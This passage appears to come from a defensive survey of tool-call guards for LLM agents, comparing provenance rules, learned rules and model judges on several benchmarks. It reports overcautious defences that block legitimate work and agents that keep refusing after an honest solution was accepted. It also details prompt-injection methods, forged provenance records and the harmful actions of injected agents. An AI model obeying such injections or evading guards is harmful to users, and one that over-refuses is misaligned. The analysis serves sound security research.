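Designers who need more can look for a proof about one particular policy. *Tether* (2026) has a model write a proof in Lean that no permitted sequence of actions breaks a stated safety condition, or propose a sequence that does. Lean checks the proof, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee. The paper proves seven such conditions for a policy of 24 rules. But the model may find neither a proof nor a counterexample, which leaves the question open.

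### What the agent does after a block

Ray's theorem about gates holds whatever the agent proposes, so a gate with correct predicates stays safe even if the agent keeps trying. A guard that sometimes misses harmful calls is less safe, because the agent can try again after each block. If a guard misses 10% of harmful calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes five harmful attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

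Blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, because the agent reads the refusal and responds to it. Ray compares two agents that behave identically without a guard. Each may start with a harmful call, and if that call goes through, the next one is harmless. If the first call is blocked, one agent turns to harmless work, but the other may try a new harmful call. A guard that must prevent all harm has to keep blocking the second agent, which can mean blocking some of its legitimate calls too. A company can't tell from recordings of unguarded runs which kind of agent it has. All replay tests have this limit, including those in NOMOS and MetaAct.

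Ray also observed the effect in practice when he ran 389 AgentDojo cases with and without a model judge as the gate. With the more lenient of two judges, 29 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of these differences could be ordinary variation between runs, but testing a guard on a live agent is safer than relying on recordings.

A refusal can also give the agent information. If a guard blocks an email because a file is confidential, the agent learns that the file is confidential and may reveal this in a later call. *Causality Laundering* (2026) therefore includes refused calls in its record of what may have influenced later ones.

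### Two payments that look the same

Memory does not help if the guard never receives the fact that matters. In run A, the user writes "send 98.70 to GB29NWBK60161331926819". In run B, the user asks for a summary of a file, and an attacker has hidden the same instruction in it. Both agents propose the same call:

```json
{"tool": "send_money",
 "args": {"recipient": "GB29NWBK60161331926819", "amount": 98.70}}
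```

A guard that receives only the call gets the same input in both runs, so no rule can allow one payment and block the other. The same was true of the engineer's and the thief's identical commands. Choosing at random does not help, because the guard must still block both payments with the same probability q.

Now suppose that 1,000 such payments reach the guard, of which users requested 900 and attackers injected 100. The expected number of errors is

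```
900q + 100(1 − q) = 100 + 800q
```

which is smallest when q = 0, so the guard makes the fewest errors by allowing everything. Every attack then succeeds.

With a provenance predicate, the guard can also check where a value came from. Suppose users named the recipient in 720 of the 900 payments they requested, and in the other 180 the account number appeared only in a bill. Users named the recipient in none of the injected payments. The guard can then block any payment whose recipient the user didn't name.

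| Rule | Requested payments blocked | Injected payments allowed | Total errors | Cost if a missed attack counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Block everything | 900 | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| Block half at random | 450 | 50 | 500 | 950 |
| Block unless the user named the recipient | 180 | 0 | 180 | 180 |

The provenance rule makes more errors than allowing everything, but it stops every attack. It is the better choice if a missed attack is more than 1.8 times as bad as a needless block. The guard still has no fact that distinguishes the other 280 payments from one another, so the same limit applies to them. Improving on that limit would require another fact, such as whether the user had asked the agent to pay that particular bill.

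Ray proves the general version for a single decision. For any share of violations a guard may miss, the information it receives determines the smallest share of legitimate calls it must block. No combination of rules and judges can do better with the same information. Extra information never makes the best possible rule worse, though a particular judge may fail to use it.

He tested this with 123 pairs of identical actions. In each pair, the instruction for one action came from the user and the instruction for the other came from untrusted tool output. A judge given only the action could do no better than chance. When the judges also received the source, a 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108, and a half-billion-parameter model gave equal scores in all 123. A predicate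 that reads a correct source label would separate every pair.

Correct labels are hard to obtain, however. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes two sessions with the same log, in which the agent recalls a fact, drafts an email and sends it. In one session, the recalled fact contains the attack, while in the other it is harmless and the attack comes from elsewhere. The log records the order of the calls but not which value the agent used.

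A guard can compare the values themselves, but an attacker can influence a choice without supplying a value. Suppose the user names two accounts, one for rent and one for savings, and a doctored letter persuades the agent to send the rent to the savings account. The recipient passes the provenance test even though the payment is wrong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) calls it an open question whether a guard can track this influence without access to the model's internal workings. FORGE avoids the question by treating everything in the context as an influence on the call.

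Attackers can also forge the records that a provenance predicate reads. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), one planted line naming the attacker's account kept the check from flagging 94–99% of the transfers it would otherwise have caught. The proposed fix accepts a value only if it came in answer to a lookup that the agent made. This stops planted messages that imitate a tool's answer, but not false answers from the tool itself.

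### Calls that run arbitrary code

Provenance describes where a call's arguments came from, but the arguments may reveal little about what the call will do. Suppose a coding agent proposes this call on Monday and again on Tuesday:

```json
{"tool": "run_command", "args": {"command": "python build.py"}}
```

An agent might run a script with the same call on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday the script builds a website. Overnight an attacker changes the file, and on Tuesday the script uploads the company's passwords. A rule that checks only the call must either allow both runs or block both.

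Even if the guard reads the script first, no program can determine for every script whether it will ever use the network. A script could open a connection only after some other program finishes, so predicting the connection would again require solving the halting problem. The script can also download more code when it runs, which the guard would not have read.

Ordinary tools can have hidden effects too. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a `write_file` tool. Its description mentions only writing a file, but its code also sends the length of the text to a metrics service. A rule that checks the path and text arguments can't detect this.

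The proposed solution has two parts. First, a program analyses the tool's code before use and lists every kind of effect it might have, such as writing files or using the network. It lists an effect if any part of the code might cause it, so it avoids the halting problem but gives some false alarms. Rejecting every tool that might do something dangerous would rule out many useful ones, because a tool that can write to any path could write to a dangerous one. The tool's developer therefore puts a small sandbox around each effect, which checks the actual path or address when the tool runs. The analysis also verifies that every effect has a sandbox.

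With this arrangement, a restricted rule such as "write only inside the project folder" applies to the file the tool is about to write, not to what the model put in the call. The client must also be able to verify that the tool's server runs the code the program analysed. Adam and colleagues have tried the approach on one real tool server, so it is at an early stage.

Without such checks, policy writers must decide in advance what each tool might do. Schneider warned that his rule against sending after reading works only if the predicate "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. For a tool that runs arbitrary commands, the only safe assumption is that any call may send anything. The email policy would then block every command after the agent had read a confidential file.

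Replacing the command tool with narrower ones, such as `run_tests`, restricts an agent less than it seems to, because tests are programs and a coding agent usually has permission to edit them. An agent that can write and run a test can do anything the test's environment allows, so the limits have to come from a sandbox around that environment.

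## How restricted rules fare against different attacks, and what they block by mistake

The results of restricted rules vary widely between tests. In one evaluation, rules made of tool names and text patterns reduced the success rate of indirect prompt injection from 20.5% to 19.2%. In another, three rules that mostly checked who had named a value reduced it from 46.5% to zero. The evaluations used different agents and benchmarks, but much of the gap is probably due to the different facts that the rules could use.

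### Rules learned from failed runs

The weaker result comes from HARD, the system in which Ruan and colleagues have a model learn from runs where an attack succeeded. HARD can respond to a failure by adding a rule that blocks a tool call, or by rewriting the guidance in the agent's prompt. Its rules have a simple form, as in this invented example:

```json
{
  "toolName": ["delete_file"],
  "paramPatterns": {"path": "^/system/"},
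  "message": "The agent may not delete system files."
}
```

The rule blocks any call to `delete_file` whose path begins with `/system/`. It cannot refer to the user's request or to where the path came from.

A model reads each failed run and decides which response fits. It should choose a rule only if the run contains a harmful call that a pattern can match without also matching many legitimate calls. If its confidence in that choice is below 0.55, HARD changes the guidance instead.

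Ruan and colleagues tested rules alone, guidance alone and the two together on AgentCanary, a benchmark in which agents work in real executable environments. For each class of attack, HARD learned from half of the tasks over five rounds. The table shows attack success on the other half, which had 52 to 83 tasks per class in the first four rows.

| Attack class | No defence | Rules only | Guidance only | Both |
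|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 66.3% | 53.0% | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 20.5% | 19.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 63.9% | 30.8% | 32.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 60.5% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.4% |
| Direct injection, refined by trial and error | 36.1% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 26.5% |
| Direct injection, spread over several requests | 30.9% | 26.5% | 4.8% | 12.1% |

Rules did best against poisoned memory, where they halved attack success and matched the guidance. Instructions planted in memory may often lead to a command with a recognisable form, like the one that stopped the security service in the stress-test example. The rules achieved almost nothing against indirect injection, where attack success fell from 20.5% to 19.2%, or from 16 successful attacks to 15 across 78 test tasks.

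A better rule writer might not have helped much. ClawKeeper, a hand-built defence that also restricts actions, let through more attacks than HARD's rules did in each of the first four classes.

Two of Ruan and colleagues' worked examples suggest when each response succeeds. In one, the attacker described a search for weak points in a computer's permissions as a security audit. The search used a recognisable command, and after just one failure HARD wrote a rule that blocked it. The guidance written after the same failure made an exception for authorised administrators, and the agent applied the exception because the attacker had called the search an audit. In the other, the attacker asked for a software package that would steal passwords. The new pattern missed it because the harm lay in what the package did as a whole, but the new guidance led the agent to refuse.

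The paper's text and its table give different figures for the combined version:

| Attack class | Text | Table |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Indirect injection | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 6.7% | 13.9% |
| Poisoned skill | 10.2% | 7.4% |

The results are averages over four evaluations according to the main text, but come from a single evaluation according to an appendix. Many percentages in the table correspond to a whole number of test tasks (for example, 53.0% is 44 of 83), which suggests the table shows a single evaluation. The combined version stops most attacks in either set of figures, but differences of a few percentage points between versions are weak evidence that one is better than another.

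### Attackers who change their approach

The last two rows of the first table come from attackers who respond to the agent. In one, an attacking model rewrites its request several times based on the agent's reactions, and Ruan and colleagues then test the strongest version against the defence. In the other, the attacker splits a harmful goal into requests that each look reasonable. Rules alone reduced attack success by about four points in both.

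For attacks spread over several requests, HARD wrote 97 rules in five rounds. Attack success fell from 36.6% to 23.2% on the tasks HARD learned from, but only from 30.9% to 26.5% on new tasks. The problem was not the number of rules but that they fit the particular attacks better than that kind of attack in general. Guidance carried over much better, with 11.0% of attacks succeeding on the tasks it came from and 4.8% on new ones.

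Guidance alone also did better here than guidance and rules together (4.8% against 12.1%). Ruan and colleagues suggest this is because each failure goes to either the rule writer or the guidance writer, but not both. When a pattern can deal with a failure, the guidance writer never receives it and has fewer examples from which to form a general principle. In one test, none of the combined version's 18 rules matched an attack in a new form, and its guidance lacked the principle that made the guidance-only agent refuse. If this explanation is right, a system that learns from failures should send every failure to both writers.

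### When the rule writer is too strict

Ruan and colleagues also changed the model that writes the rules and guidance, while keeping the agent the same. These results are for the combined version against poisoned memory:

| Model writing the defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 57.8% | 88.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 13.9% | 85.9% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.7% | 85.3% | 96.2% |
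| Qwen3.7-Max | 13.5% | 74.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.3% | 7.2% | 94.9% |

With GPT-5.5 as the writer, utility under attack fell to 7.2%, so the agent did very little of what users had asked for. More attacks also succeeded than with any other writer. Because GPT-5.5 wrote both the rules and the guidance, the figures don't show which caused the drop in utility.

This failure did not show up in benign utility, which stayed at 94.9%. Ruan and colleagues measured benign utility on 25 tasks from a separate benchmark, PinchBench, and these may have little in common with the tasks that the defence blocked. An organisation that tests new rules only on unrelated everyday tasks could miss the same failure.

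Guidance had a similar drawback against indirect injection. It cut attack success to 1.3%, but utility under attack fell from 24.2% to 6.7%. Rules alone kept utility at 24.0% but gave little protection.

### Nine attack goals and three rules

The stronger result comes from NOMOS. AgentDojo includes no security policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four environments and had NOMOS compile them. The banking policy became three rules:

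- The agent may pay only recipients whom the user has named or paid before (more precisely, any account in the transaction history).
- The agent may set a new password only if the user supplied it.
- The agent may not change anything unless the user's own messages ask for a change.

AgentDojo's banking attacks have nine goals. Seven involve a payment to the attacker, and the first rule blocks these whatever the amount or attached message. The password rule covers another. The rule about requested changes blocks the last, which is to redirect a scheduled payment with a tool that the first rule doesn't cover.

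An attack can fail because the agent ignores it, so Yu and colleagues counted how often the agent attempted the attacker's call. It did so in 183 of 432 attacked runs, and the guard refused the call every time. In a third of the 432 runs, the injected text also claimed that the user had approved the change and that the payee was already known. These claims made no difference because they never enter the guard's store of facts. Yu and colleagues wrote this version of the attack themselves, so it is weaker evidence than an independent attempt to defeat the guard.

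The 0% figure also leaves out some payments the user had not asked for. In 15 of the 432 runs, the agent responded to the injection by paying someone already in the user's transaction history, and the rules allowed it. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, this happened in 11 of 140 runs, and the payments totaled $41,250. AgentDojo recorded these attacks as failures because the attacker received nothing.

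The guard stopped nearly all attacks in the other environments too, though at very different costs in legitimate work:

| Environment | Attack success, no guard | Attack success, NOMOS | Benign utility, no guard | Benign utility, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

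The travel figure is based on only five attacks. Four would succeed if the agent just recommended a hotel in its answer, which a guard on tool calls cannot block. The fifth created the calendar event that a weakly compiled rule let through.

With Llama as the agent, AgentDojo recorded an attack success rate of 10.5% in Slack, even though the guard refused every malicious call in those runs, because AgentDojo scores the attacker's goal in those runs by the calls the agent attempted rather than by what changed. In two travel runs, a malicious call did get through. One sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named for an ordinary email. A rule about recipients can't stop this, because only the contents were unacceptable.

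AgentDojo's scores can also miss harm. Across eight workspace runs, the Llama agent deleted 37 of the user's emails on the attacker's instructions. The guard then blocked the step that would have sent information to the attacker, so AgentDojo counted these runs as failed attacks.

Yu and colleagues knew the benchmark's attacks when they wrote the policies for Slack, travel and workspace and the extra predicates those policies needed. A company writing its policy before an attack would not have this advantage.

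### Patterns and provenance

Suppose an instruction hidden in a bill makes an agent pay account A, and a model then writes a rule to prevent this from happening again. The table compares three possible rules on four later payments.

| Rule | Account A again | Account B, from a new attack | Account the user typed | Genuine account printed in a bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block account A | block | allow | allow | allow |
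| Block every account number | block | block | block | block |
| Block accounts the user has not named | block | block | allow | block |

A text pattern can be as narrow as the first rule or as broad as the second, but a pattern that checks only the account number can't express the third. That rule needs a record of where the number came from, which HARD's rules did not have. In the table, the third rule's only mistake is blocking the genuine bill.

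The Slack tests allow a direct comparison because they use the same agent, attacks and policy. The attacks that still succeeded in those tests failed once Yu and colleagues repaired the provenance condition, which had never applied.

Other differences between the studies probably also matter. Many of HARD's agents could run arbitrary commands, and there are many ways to write a harmful command, while AgentDojo's tools have named arguments and its attackers pursue only a few goals in each environment. Even without a defence, HARD's agent resisted about four in five indirect injections, and those that succeeded may have been unusually hard to recognise. Neither group ran its rules on the other's benchmark, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

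Patterns have an advantage over provenance rules when the attacker types the request, because a provenance rule treats whatever the attacker names as trusted. HARD's patterns reduced direct injections by 13 points because they can match a dangerous command regardless of who asked for it.

### Rules derived from the user's request

Shi and colleagues report that Progent, which derives its rules from the user's request, reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer. The initial policy for each task accounted for most of the reduction, since attack success was 2.5% when that policy stayed fixed for the whole run. When a person reviewed each initial policy and every change that widened it, no attacks succeeded.

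On Agent Security Bench, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. A model that chooses permitted tools by their descriptions has little basis for telling these tools apart. Hand-written rules based on knowledge of which tools were trustworthy stopped all of these attacks.

Yu and colleagues reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using the same 26-billion-parameter open model for both the agent and the rule writer. They also ran three simpler defences that come with AgentDojo.

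| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking tool results with delimiters | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Choosing permitted tools for each task | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

All sixteen attacks that succeeded against Progent occurred in tasks where the user asked the agent to send money without giving the account number. Twelve were in two bill-paying tasks, and the other four were in refund tasks, where the agent had to find the recipient in the transaction history.

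The comparison favours NOMOS in some respects. Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy behind its rules and revised it after seeing how it affected legitimate tasks, while Progent had to work from the request, the tool descriptions and what the agent found along the way. Yu and colleagues could run only the automatic version of Progent, and the model writing its rules was much smaller than the one Shi and colleagues used. With 16 legitimate tasks, the 8-point difference in benign utility between the two guards could easily be due to chance.

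The rerun shows that the two sources of rules fail in different cases. An organisation's policy, written before anyone makes a request, can limit payments to known payees, but it can't specify which of them a user wants to pay that day. That is why the injected payments to known payees got through NOMOS. A rule written for the task could have stopped some of them.

### Broken policies without an attacker

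The rules an organisation cares about are often ordinary ones, such as getting a customer's consent before changing a booking. Yu and colleagues measured violations of such rules on τ²-Bench, judged by rules they had written separately from the ones the guard enforced.

| | Airline, no guard | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no guard | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
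| Share of those calls that broke policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

In retail, the agent stayed about as active as before but broke the policy far less often. It completed about as many tasks, and fewer of them involved a violation. This last gain depends on reading the confirmation clause strictly. Under the lenient reading, the share of tasks completed without a violation rises by less than one percentage point, although the violation rate still drops from 13.6% to 5.3%.

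The airline agent made a third as many changes with the guard as without it, yet it completed more tasks. Many airline tasks test whether the agent correctly refuses a request, so blocking a forbidden change can turn a failure into a success.

With Llama as the agent, the guard raised task completion from 22.8% to 46.8%, while calls that changed data fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs. The guarded agent completed its task in 117 runs, so at least 89 of those successes involved no change. Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 airline tasks as requiring a refusal, so an agent that never changed anything might score close to 48%. The guard prevented many violations, but the higher score is poor evidence that this agent became better at serving customers who were entitled to a change.

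### Customers who mislead the agent

A dishonest customer is harder to guard against with provenance, because the customer's requests do come from the user. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against such customers in a simulated shop. The customer, played by GPT-5.6 Sol, wants something the shop's policy forbids, such as a refund as a new gift card sent to an unapproved address. The customer has a plausible story, can't see the policy and tries different forms of persuasion when the agent refuses. If none works, the customer accepts a permitted alternative where there is one.

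Each of the 17 scenario types also has at least one honest counterpart. One counterpart to the gift-card scenario is a customer who wants the refund on a card already linked to the account.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues compared two guards. Their version of ToolGuard applies fixed checks, written from the policy, to the call's arguments, the database and earlier tool results. Their version of PolicyGuard has a model read the whole conversation as well, and it lets the call through if the model's check produces an error. The averages over six agents can be calculated from their results:

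| Guard | Failure rate | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| ToolGuard | 30.9% | 63.3% |
| PolicyGuard | 29.9% | 56.8% |

A run counts as a failure if the agent takes a forbidden action or doesn't reach the permitted outcome. The remaining 30.9% may therefore include runs in which the agent broke no policy but kept refusing after the customer had accepted a legitimate solution.

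The paired score measures whether an agent can refuse a dishonest customer and still serve honest ones. For each scenario s, let r be 1 if the agent handled it safely and explicitly refused the forbidden request, and 0 otherwise. Let c be the share of the matching honest tasks that the agent completed. The score is the average of the products:

```
score = (r₁c₁ + r₂c₂ + … + rₙcₙ) / n
```

An agent that refuses everyone scores zero, because c is always zero. An agent that refuses every dishonest customer and serves half of the honest ones scores 50%.

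The model judge's failure rate was only one point lower than that of the fixed checks, and its paired score was 6.5 points worse, which means that it interfered more with honest customers. The small difference in failure rate is surprising, because fixed checks can miss violations that are visible only in the dialogue. But several of the shop's rules refer to records, such as whether the account has a matching approval for a gift card, and a fixed check can look up the approval regardless of what the customer says.

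Kang and colleagues found the reverse on airline tasks, where ToolGuard blocked too many legitimate changes and PolicyGuard did better. The two studies used different policies, and their checks differed despite having the same name. The quality of the checks, and how much of a policy depends on records, may matter more than the choice between a rule and a judge.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues also had customers complete an honest, unrelated request before starting the deception. Without a guard, the average failure rate rose by 17 points to 56.3%. Resending the policy to the agent before the deception did not lower the combined failure rate of the two agents tested this way. The comparison of guards used conversations without this opening. A check that looks only at the call and the database should return the same result however friendly the conversation has been, but a judge that reads the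 conversation could be influenced in the same way as the agent.

### Legitimate work that looks like an attack

Provenance rules reduced benign utility most clearly in Slack. Without a guard, the agent completed 19 of 21 legitimate tasks. It completed 12 (57.1%) under the rules with the inactive condition and 3 (14.3%) after the repair that stopped the remaining attacks.

Most of the tasks blocked by mistake required the agent to act on something it had read. If a user asks for a summary of the article that Bob posted, the agent has to open a link that the user never typed. An injected instruction to open a malicious link produces the same kind of call, so the rule blocks both. Giving the rule more information, such as who posted the link, would help only if attackers could not post under a trusted name.

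In banking and travel, users more often name the payee, hotel or restaurant, and the losses were 8 points in banking and 5 in travel. With only 16 banking tasks and 20 travel tasks, neither loss is statistically distinguishable from zero. The weak calendar rule also helped keep the travel loss small, because it allowed legitimate events as well as the attacker's. Under another compilation of the travel policy, with a stricter calendar rule, the agent completed 60% of tasks instead of 70%.

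Whether such a cost is worth paying depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let a be the share of requests that an attacker targets, s the fall in attack success, and u the fall in benign utility. Let L be the damage from one successful attack, measured in lost legitimate tasks. Leaving aside what happens to the user's own task in attacked runs, the guard is worth using if

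```
a × s × L  >  (1 − a) × u
```

Suppose that attackers target one request in 1,000. Solving for L with Yu and colleagues' figures gives the damage at which the guard breaks even:

| Environment | Fall in attack success (s) | Fall in benign utility (u) | Break-even damage (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5 points | 8.3 points | about 180 lost tasks |
| Travel | 6.4 points | 5.0 points | about 780 lost tasks |
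| Slack | 70.5 points | 76.2 points | about 1,080 lost tasks |
| Workspace | 7.3 points | 22.5 points | about 3,080 lost tasks |

An emptied bank account could easily be worse than having to pay 180 bills by hand. The workspace rules are the hardest to justify, even though they block far less legitimate work than the Slack rules, because the unguarded agent already resisted most of the workspace attacks. A more effective attack than AgentDojo's standard message would lower the threshold for justifying them.

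In these figures, every block counts as a lost task, but a guard can also pause a call and ask the user. Yu and colleagues' first banking policy required a separate confirmation. They removed this requirement because it blocked legitimate work in AgentDojo, where users give a single instruction and can't answer questions. A real customer could look at the account number on the December bill and approve the payment. The provenance rule would then add one question instead of blocking the task, but the customer would have to notice if the number was wrong.
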